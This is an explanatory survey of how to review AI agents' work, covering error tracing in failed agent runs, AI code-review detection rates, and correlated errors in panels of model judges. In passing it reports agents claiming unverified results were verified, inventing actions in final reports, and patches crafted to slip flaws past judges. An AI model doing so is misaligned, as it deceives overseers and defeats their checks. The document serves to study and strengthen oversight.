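The error that causes a run to fail often occurs long before the failure shows, so a reviewer who reads only the end of the record may miss it. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original error. In the 88 runs where they could measure its position, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure showed was 67% of the run. The most common errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). An early plan or list of facts is therefore a good place to start reading.

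As noted earlier, 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before they failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. Some agents passed a placeholder to a tool in place of a real access key or file path. Searching a record for words such as "simulated", "placeholder" and "assume" takes seconds and might catch some of these cases.

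A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. The agents typically responded with a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. A reviewer who finds a false claim should therefore look for later steps that relied on it.

In 25 of 58 runs by one system in the study, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A reviewer who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect this.

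That last count comes from a simple text search, but the other figures rely on Anthropic's Claude, which annotated every run without a person repeating the work. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of their label. Some difference is expected, since the first error need not be the decisive one. A larger limitation is that the analysis covered only failed runs. Successful runs might also contain remarks that look like evidence of an error, and nobody counted how many false alarms those would cause. The tasks were question answering and programming in closed test environments, and hardly any run changed an outside system.

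### What to show the reviewer

The full record contains the evidence, but it is long and includes the agent's own arguments that it succeeded. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested several ways of presenting the record to a reviewer. They had a model review 339 code changes that agents had written for 113 tasks, and counted how many of 882 known problems its comments covered. The same model had identified those problems by comparing each change with a reference solution, which it did not see during the reviews. The reviewer could always inspect the code.

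| What the reviewer received besides the code | Known problems found |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 23.03% |
| The full record | 25.87% |
| The full record, to consult after reading the code | 27.08% |
| The full record, with instructions to pick out useful evidence first | 27.83% |
| Only the messages of the user and the agent | 29.03% |
| A list of questions, each linked to evidence in the record | 30.35% |

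Reviewers with the full record opened only about 10% of its text, and in two of the six set-ups they did slightly worse than reviewers with the code alone. To make the list of questions, the reviewer first went through the record and wrote down what might be wrong, where in the code to look and how to test it. The list helped most with the 51 problems that explained why a change had failed its tests. Reviewers with the list found 40.40% of these, compared with 22.90% for reviewers with the code alone.

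Only the reviewer given just the code did not receive the user's request, so some of the other reviewers' advantage may come from knowing what the task was. This does not affect the differences among the other five rows, which suggest that selected parts of the record are more useful than the whole record. The study measured only how many known problems the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether any of these methods raised more false alarms.

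The agent's messages were useful partly because they contained claims the reviewer could test. One agent was extending a Python library that converts raw data into objects and lets developers supply their own conversion functions. It added a second way to convert data and said this would still use the developers' functions. The reviewer supplied a function that always returned 999 and ran the new code on the input "1". The code returned 1 instead of 999, so the agent's claim was false.

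Checking the agent's report seems to conflict with the earlier advice to keep the agent's argument from the reviewer. The evidence that such arguments mislead reviewers is mixed. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) ran a randomised test in which model judges saw some code changes with the agent's final message and some without it. The message did not make any of the three judges accept failed changes measurably more often.

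Other kinds of context do have an effect. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether pieces of code had security flaws, and changed only the text around the code. Telling the models that an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable had an average effect of 23.5% on the study's measure of how far their verdicts moved, and describing the task in a reassuring or alarming way had an effect of 33.2%. The models became more or less willing to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, and when they changed a verdict to "vulnerable" they often could not identify the real flaw. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that confident reasoning by an agent raised its judged success well above its true success.

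One possible explanation is that describing the work to a reviewer does little harm, while claiming that it is good or already approved does more. The false expert verdict that misled the judges in Brown and colleagues' study fits this explanation, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Either way, removing earlier verdicts and wording the request neutrally takes almost no effort.

The reviewer's instructions matter as well as the material. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the records of a simulated customer-service desk. A small model that saw every step and was told to check each one caught all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged, and raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs. But when the fault was an invented promise in the reply, it caught only 9 of 50. In one case, the reply said the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although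 the record showed no cancellation. The model found all six steps correct and approved the run. Asking it to judge the reply instead, with the steps still in view, helped little. The result depends on four invented sentences and one small model, and a stronger model might do better. It is still a good reason to ask about the report's claims one by one, as FaithDetector does, and not to assume that a reviewer of the steps will also check the report.

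A practical arrangement is to review the work twice. In the first review, the reviewer works without the agent's messages, as recommended earlier, and commits to a verdict. In the second, a fresh reviewer gets the record and a list of the report's claims, but not the first verdict, and tests each claim. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that each review would find problems the other missed. Of 355 known problems in one set-up, the reviewer found 71 both ways, 58 only with the list of questions, and 28 only with the code alone. Some of that difference is probably chance, since two identical reviews would also differ a little.

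## What one reviewer catches and misses

The worked example in the first section assumed a reviewer who rejects 60% of defective work and 10% of sound work. When researchers test reviewers on realistic code changes, most catch less than 60% of the defective work, even with good instructions. Nearly all the measurements come from code, because tests and later bug reports show which changes were defective.

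### Defects that people had already missed

To measure a detection rate, researchers need work whose defects they already know. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes its test cases from SWE-bench Verified, which pairs real bugs in open-source Python projects with their fixes. A model first removed changes that did not correct an earlier mistake. For each remaining fix, the researchers searched the project's history for the pull request that had introduced the faulty lines, and dropped any bug that they could not trace to exactly one pull request. This left 174 of the 500 tasks. They then gave reviewers the older pull requests as if they were new.

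One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. A Django function turns web addresses in a text into links and should leave any punctuation after the address outside the link. It calculated where to cut using a version of the address with ordinary characters, but then cut a version in which characters such as "<" are written as longer codes. Part of a code could therefore end up outside the link as stray letters. A reviewer was credited with a detection only if it pointed out this fault. Other correct comments counted as useful.

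Four models reviewed each pull request in a single pass, and again with prompts to look for what they had missed and revise the review. The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google. Three other models judged all the comments, and the table gives averages across these three judges.

| Reviewer | Known defects found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini, with revision | 33.7% | 72.6% |
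| GPT-5.2, with revision | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with revision | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Gemini Code Assist missed more than nine in ten of the known defects, but a team that judged it by whether its comments were worth reading would have been satisfied, because readers can't rate comments that a reviewer failed to make. Usefulness was also harder to judge than detection. The three judges' figures for this tool ranged from 58% to 98% for usefulness, but only from 7.5% to 8.6% for detection.

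The two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found severe defects more easily. With revision, they found 46% and 49% of the high-severity defects, but only 27% and 26% of the medium ones. The two smaller models showed no clear difference. The type of defect seemed to matter less, though the groups were small. GPT-5.2 found 36% of faults in a program's logic and structure and 30% of faults in how components work together, while GPT-5-mini found 34% and 37%. GPT-5.2 found none of the seven defects that came from missing or misunderstood requirements, but seven cases are too few to support a conclusion.

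The one-third detection rate is specific to this sample and test setup. Each defect had entered a project and stayed there until somebody reported it, so the sample leaves out everything human reviewers caught at the time. The models in the table also had no tools and could not run code. On the other hand, the bugs and their fixes are public, and some models may have seen them in training.

### More comments, more noise

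A reviewer can find more defects by commenting on more things. This raises its recall (the share of known problems it finds) but tends to lower its precision (the share of its comments that are right).

In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured what AI reviewers catch and miss on 200 real pull requests, for which experienced engineers had verified a list of 1,505 review comments. OpenCodeReview is their own tool, built mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba. It gives each changed file to a separate model session, with a checklist for that type of file and a few tools for reading the rest of the project. Another session then checks the comments against the code change alone and deletes any that the change contradicts. It can't add comments and must keep any it can't disprove. The researchers compared the tool with the review commands of two general coding agents, using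 the same models.

| Reviewer | Comments made | Comments that matched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenCodeReview with Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 301 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 435 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| OpenCodeReview with GPT-5.5 | 728 | 234 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 266 | 74 | 27.8% | 4.9% |

With the same model, Claude Code found 134 more of the listed problems than OpenCodeReview, but someone would have had to read about 30 comments on each pull request instead of four or five. The precision figures are probably too low for every tool, because a correct comment counts as an error if the problem it identifies isn't on the list.

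With the newer Claude Opus 4.8, OpenCodeReview made only 465 comments, and its recall fell to 11.7% while its precision rose to 37.8%. Anyone who changes a reviewer's model should therefore measure its detection rate again. The experiment compares whole systems, so it does not show how much the deleting session contributed.

### Small changes and large ones

Tests with planted bugs can make a reviewer look much better than it is. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests. The real pull requests were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with 5 for the changes with planted bugs.

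The true drop is probably smaller, because the researchers inferred the locations of the real bugs from the lines that a fix had changed instead of having people label them. On a separate set of 50 real pull requests with comments written by people, the same model found 41% of the listed problems, with a precision of 33%. This is still far below its result on planted bugs, so a team testing its reviewer should include changes as large and untidy as those the team normally makes.

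The models also found some kinds of fault far more often than others. All five found about 70% of the security faults, such as code that lets a user's input alter a database command. Four of the five found none of the faults that make a program slow, and the fifth found under 5%. A reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether a query that fetches every row of a table will be slow, because that depends on the size of the table.

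*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) also found that reviewing agents did worse on larger changes. Their odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of the project, other files or a running program. The odds were also 1.9 times as high for more severe bugs, but less than half as high for bugs that made the software harder to use.

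### Verdicts from a reviewer that can run the code

None of these figures includes a false alarm rate, which can only be measured on work known to be sound. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both rates on recent models in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django, and had to pass or fail each one. The models could read the whole project, run it and write their own tests, but could not see messages from the agent that wrote the patch. Every patch had passed the benchmark's usual tests. The researchers applied stricter tests, rechecked every label, and classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. They also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

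| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Cost per review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 (33%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 (53%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 (55%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

The counts for Sonnet and Haiku include a few unusable verdicts, which the researchers treated as rejections. Low effort was a poor tradeoff. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, Opus did no separate reasoning before its verdict, and it approved the patch every time. Even at the best setting, the reviewer approved 45% of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, about 9% of the patches Opus approves at high effort will be wrong.

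The reviewers noticed many of the defects they let through. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, they passed wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. They had been told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and they apparently decided that the defect did not qualify.

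The reviewers may often have been right. Another model compared the stricter tests with the original requests and judged that the request clearly called for the tested behaviour in only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. In 32 it did not, and most of the rest were unclear. Opus rejected five of the six clear cases at medium or high effort. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a reviewer does much better when the requirement is explicit. The comments that come with an approval are also worth reading, because a defect the reviewer dismissed may matter to the person who asked for the work.

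### When the reviewer may rewrite the work

Some teams let the reviewer correct the work instead of commenting on it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium- and high-difficulty programming-contest problems. Either Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) wrote a draft program. A reviewer then read the problem and the draft and returned a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. The reviewer could not run code. Hidden tests scored both the draft and the final program.

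| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

A fix is a failing draft that passes after review, and a regression is a working draft that fails after review. When Claude reviewed its own work, its pass rate did not change because three fixes were offset by three regressions. Codex also caused regressions. In one, it replaced Claude's working method for finding the median of a moving window with one that failed. In another, it removed from its own program a check that had protected a rare case.

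A reviewer who can only comment may waste somebody's time, but one who can rewrite the work may also break it. With *b* for the share of drafts that are defective, *r* for the share of defective drafts that the reviewer repairs and *h* for the share of sound drafts that it breaks, the review changes the pass rate by:

*br* − (1 − *b*)*h*

Review can do more harm than good when the drafts are already good, because few programs need repair and many can be broken. Claude wrote only ten failing programs and Codex broke 13 working ones, so Codex would have made the results worse even if it had repaired all ten. It would also have done net harm if it had reviewed Claude's drafts as well as it reviewed its own. On its own drafts, Codex repaired 64% of the failing programs and broke 7% of the working ones. At those rates, it would have fixed about six of Claude's programs and broken about eight.

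The experiment tested one pair of models, both since replaced by newer versions, on short programs rather than changes to a large project. Claude also wrote better programs than Codex, so its better reviewing may only reflect its greater general ability. Some fixes were trivial. In one, Claude removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

The prompt may have encouraged rewriting, since the reviewer had to produce a program in every case. It would be safer to ask the reviewer first whether the draft has a specific defect, and to leave the draft alone if the reviewer can't name one. If the reviewer changes the draft, every machine check should run again, because the earlier results apply only to the previous version.

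Sending comments back to the author avoids this risk but requires another round of review. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,269 real reviews that went through several rounds. The models did worse as the rounds went on. They forgot earlier defects or confused fixed defects with open ones. Requiring the reviewer to go through a written list of open defects in each round might prevent some of these errors.

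### Accepting missed defects to reduce false alarms

OpenAI deliberately built its code reviewer to stay silent about some possible defects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers ignore or switch off a tool that wastes their time, after which it catches nothing. They therefore want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

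P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm distracts them for another 5 minutes. If the bug would take an hour to deal with later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. The threshold is 60% for a bug that would take 20 minutes, and about 3% for one that would take an eight-hour day. A single threshold for all comments would therefore be wasteful. Users can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to report only critical, certain faults, as many findings as possible, or something in between.

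False alarms matter less when an agent works unattended and another agent can check each review comment before a person sees it. A false alarm then takes a little computing instead of a developer's attention, so it makes sense to let the reviewer report more. OpenAI similarly favours catching as many mistakes as possible in the automatic checks it uses to train coding models, but favours precision in the reviewer that developers use.

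Better evidence can help a reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found this when they compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the changed lines with one that could also search the whole project and run code. Running code lets a reviewer test a suspicion before reporting it, and searching the project lets it check whether another file already deals with the problem. Further training for code review improved the results again.

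At OpenAI, the reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on people's pull requests. These figures show that developers often find the comments worth acting on, but they don't measure how many defects the reviewer misses. In a test on problems that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found fewer in Codex's code than in human code. When it had less time to think, the number it found fell more sharply for Codex's code than for human code.

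Even the people who receive a comment can misjudge it. In a talk about the same reviewer, Trębacz (2025) described comments on her own code that she thought were wrong until an hour of investigation showed the reviewer was right. She also said that people had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code was safe to release.

A trial at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, gives some idea of what such a reviewer adds to human review. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how engineers reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them. All of these changes had passed the original review, but in about 22% of the incidents, the engineers responsible said that Codex's comments would have made a difference. However, this is OpenAI's account of its own product, the engineers already knew what had gone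 wrong, and the account does not cover how many false alarms Codex would have raised on harmless changes.

### Reviewing the same model's work

A fresh session removes the bias that Khullar and colleagues found when a model rates work from its own conversation, but it may not remove a model's preference for its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge work by all twelve. The judges decided whether each piece of work met a condition that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. The researchers measured self-preference by dividing the rate at which a judge passed its own failing work by the rate at which it passed failing work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no preference.

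On software tests, the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 20 for GPT-5. Four of the twelve judges showed no clear preference. GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it sounds, because the model judged 97% of all the tests correctly and so must rarely have passed another model's failures. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few were statistically significant. On replies to medical questions, where a vote among five models served as the right answer, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, and several judges were stricter with their own replies than with those of other models.

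A model may approve its own mistakes because of limited ability as well as favouritism. If it failed a test because it misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again as a judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not separating a model's bias from its ability at the task. The difference matters to anyone trying to repair the judge, but much less to someone choosing a reviewer, since both causes make a model more likely to approve its own mistakes.

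A different model is a sensible reviewer if it is about as capable as the model that did the work. In the experiment with Claude and Codex, Codex did harm when it reviewed the work of Claude, the stronger model. However, it repaired 21 of its own failing programs, so self-review can be worth doing.

Different models can also learn the same wrong answer from the same public sources. Shen and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write the official fixes for the Django problems without seeing the project, and it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that were not in the problem descriptions. When reviewing patches at medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong ones where it could recall the whole fix, and 27% where it could recall only part. It may have compared the patches with the fix it remembered instead of with the requirement, but the problems it remembered fully may also have been harder to review.

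### How one human reviewer compares

A single human reviewer also misses a lot, but how much depends heavily on what that person is looking for. In the experiment for *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers reviewed code that failed to check user input. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. According to a summary in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed a common and easily detected vulnerability, but many found it once they knew there was one.

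*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested a milder prompt on 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience. Asking them to pay attention to security made them eight times as likely to find the vulnerabilities. This means that at most one in eight reviewers found them without the prompt, though the share could have been higher if the figure compares odds instead of probabilities. A security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the faults in the code.

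These figures aren't directly comparable with the 33% in *CR-Bench-v2* or the 55% for Opus 5.5, because the faults and the code were different. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) compares human and automated reviewers on the same pull requests. Every automated tool did much worse than the human reviewers, often while making more comments. But the benchmark's tests cover issues raised in the original reviews, which favours the human reviewers. *CR-Bench-v2* has the opposite bias, because it contains only defects that people let through.

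A person who reads the model's review first may add less to it than they could. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which developers who started from an automated review found hardly any planted faults beyond those it listed, and no more in total than developers who worked without one. The automated reviews came from an older version of ChatGPT, so a current model might raise the total. Because the developers tended to stop at the model's list, it makes sense to have people write down their own findings before they read it.

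### What to expect from one reviewer

Given the right evidence, one reviewer usually catches:

- Local faults that the reviewer can reproduce. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that ends one step too early, in every run. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 216 of 232 rejections came with a failing input or a command that demonstrated the problem. It is an inference that this reliability extends to other work, such as a wrong total in a spreadsheet. It does not extend to long code changes, where detection falls sharply.

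One reviewer often misses:

- Requirements that nobody wrote down. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, detection ranged from 0% to 100% when a bug could be recognised only by someone who knew the conventions of a field. One function estimated a rate between two known values by the wrong method for its field. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data were in order and declared the function correct. Song's reviewers, described earlier, likewise missed most failures to handle the circumstances in which the work would be used.
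- Effects outside the reviewer's view. The lower odds of finding bugs that require other files or a running program support this entry, as do the slow queries that almost no model noticed. Access to the whole project helps with other files. It is an inference that it helps little with effects outside the project, such as an email that the agent has already sent.
- Assumptions that the reviewer shares with the author. Pombal and colleagues' results support this for a model that reviews its own work. For two different models, it is partly an inference from the overlap in what they have learned, and the next section looks at how often their errors coincide.
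- Faults that the author has hidden on purpose. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a model judge had an average accuracy of only 55.4% at detecting patches built to slip a security flaw past it. Trębacz warns that a coding model might learn to write code that its reviewer does not flag, especially at OpenAI, where the same model does both jobs. She did not report that this had happened, so the risk in ordinary agent work remains an inference.

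## What a panel adds to one reviewer

The best reviewer in Shen and colleagues' experiment approved 45% of the wrong patches. One response is to ask several reviewers and go with the majority. Whether a panel does better than one reviewer depends on how often its members make the same mistakes and on the rule for combining their verdicts.

### The case for more votes

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. It covers groups that choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that have an odd number of voters, so they can't tie. He assumed that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance *p*, greater than one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

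Suppose that three reviewers are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. For a panel of *n* reviewers, the general rule is:

P(majority right) = the sum, over every *i* greater than *n*/2, of C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* reviewers out of *n*. With nine reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives a 90% chance that the majority is right.

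Reviewers of agents' work often break both of the theorem's main assumptions. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, so the panel is worse than any of its members. A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 20% of work is defective, a reviewer who rejects a third of defective work and a tenth of sound work is right 79% of the time, mainly because most of the work is sound and the reviewer approves most of it. On defective work, the same reviewer is right only a third of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version of the theorem for votes that are independent only given the truth, which requires each juror to be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Many of the reviewers described so far fail that condition on defective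 work.

Keeping reviewers apart is also not enough to make them independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, jurors who never speak to each other can still all be wrong if they heard the same lying witness. A shared language, method or noisy room may also lead them to the same error. Models that review the same patch can share errors too, because they read the same ambiguous request, lack the same file and have learned from much of the same public text.

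### Counting effective votes

*Error correlation* measures how far reviewers are wrong on the same items. To calculate it for two reviewers, give both of them the same items with known answers, and write down 1 for each item a reviewer gets wrong and 0 for each one they get right. The correlation *r* between the two lists is:

*r* = [P(both wrong) − *e*₁*e*₂] / √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates. Two independent reviewers who are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9%. If they are in fact both wrong on 17%, *r* is 0.08/0.21, or about 0.38.

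The *effective number of votes* is how many independent reviewers would carry as much information as a given panel. It comes from comparing how much an average of votes varies. If each of *k* votes has variance *v* and the mean correlation between them is *r*, their average has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives:

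effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A panel of *k* reviewers is worth *k* votes if there is no correlation between them, and one vote if the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of *r* between those extremes, a panel is never worth more than 1/*r* votes, however large it is. At a correlation of 0.4, two reviewers are worth 1.43 votes, three are worth 1.67, nine are worth 2.14, and no panel is worth more than 2.5. The measure does not depend on how good the reviewers are, so nine independent reviewers who are usually wrong would still count as nine votes.

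### Nine judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the correct one. Kohli also tested the judges on a second set of sentence pairs, and on choosing the better of two explanations and the better of two chatbot replies.

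| Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing a reply | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

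The nine judges' votes were equivalent to about two independent votes on every task. The panel beat its best member once, by a margin that could easily be due to chance, and lost to it three times. Five judges provided 90% as many effective independent votes as nine did.

Agreement among the nine judges was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would have been if their errors were independent. On the main set, all nine gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them. Unanimous answers from equally accurate, independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where at least one judge dissented.

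Pairs that people also found hard explain only a small part of why the judges were wrong together. Kohli grouped the pairs by how much people had disagreed about them and predicted an independent panel's accuracy within each group. Difficulty of this kind explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy on the main set, or 13.5% with finer groups. Even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Some pairs may be hard for models and easy for people, but a panel of models would still tend to be wrong together on those.

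Choosing models from different developers made little difference. Pairs of judges from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Part of that fall comes from having seven judges instead of nine, but seven judges at the original mean correlation would still have given 2.09 effective votes. The most accurate models tended to fail on the same items.

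Changing the instructions didn't help either. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the answers barely changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. One method estimated each judge's typical errors from the pattern of votes alone, and another gave more weight to judges who had been more accurate on other items. At best, these closed 11% of the gap. A third method, which also took the correlations into account, closed 21% on the replies but did worse than a plain majority on the explanations. No weighting can produce the right answer if all nine judges are wrong about an item.

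A panel can still be a good choice, largely because it protects a team from picking a bad judge. Kohli identified the best judge by looking at the correct answers, which a team choosing a reviewer often lacks. On the main set, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

The study also has limits that matter for agents' work. In all four tasks, the judges chose from a short list of answers, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for code review. A reviewer who can run a program has evidence that none of these judges had. Several of the models are also old. Where people disagree about a sentence pair, the most common answer may not be correct.

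A much larger panel gives nearly the same result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three similar language tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by the same measure. They also estimated that between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would match the full range of human opinion as closely as the panel did.

The same researchers searched for better panels of five and seven judges. Swapping at most two members of the most accurate panel raised a measure of its diversity by 25–56% and its accuracy by 0.1–1.1 points. The models removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. A weaker judge can therefore improve a panel more than a strong one that repeats the others' votes, but the gain in accuracy was small and finding the right swap required knowing the correct answers.

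### Why earlier panels did better

Using a panel of models became popular after more encouraging results. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human judges on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

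| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel of three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost about one seventh as much. It also gave fairer scores, because each of its three models tended to score its own answers too high and the other two models' scores reduced that bias.

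Verga and colleagues list results for every panel member, so Kohli isn't quite right to reconcile the two studies by saying that they compared their panel with the average judge. The panel narrowly beat its best member on two sets and narrowly lost to it on the third, much like Kohli's main result. The large gain was over GPT-4, a poor judge for this task. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 relied on its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers, and an instruction not to overthink raised its score on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725. A cheap panel can therefore be a good substitute for an expensive, untested judge without being much better than its own best member.

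The studies also differ in that Verga and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer for each question, while Kohli's judges had to rely on what they already knew.

### The same judges with better evidence

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, tested the same judges with different evidence. They made false versions of true factual claims by altering a number or swapping a name. Three small models from different developers then accepted or rejected each claim, true or false, first from memory and later with a trusted passage about the subject. The researchers calculated the correlation between the models' verdicts on the false claims only. This excludes false alarms, so the figure is more useful for assessing the risk of missed defects.

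Without the passages, the correlation between the judges' misses was 0.402 for false numbers and 0.368 for false names. Among false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with false numbers, about three times the rate expected from independent judges. All three accepted 3.1% of those with false names, about 18 times the expected rate. With the passages, no false claim in either group was accepted by all three.

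That is close to a best case, because the passages directly contradicted the altered claims. A harder test used 190 scientific claims that published research contradicts. The judges unanimously accepted ten from memory and none when they had the abstract of the relevant paper. Even with the abstracts, their misses were somewhat correlated (0.108), so the evidence reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them.

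Larger models did not solve the problem. One panel included models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 12 billion for the small ones. Judging from memory, it accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims unanimously and 44 by majority. When the researchers had the same panel check every claim it had accepted against the abstract, it accepted only two of the 44 again.

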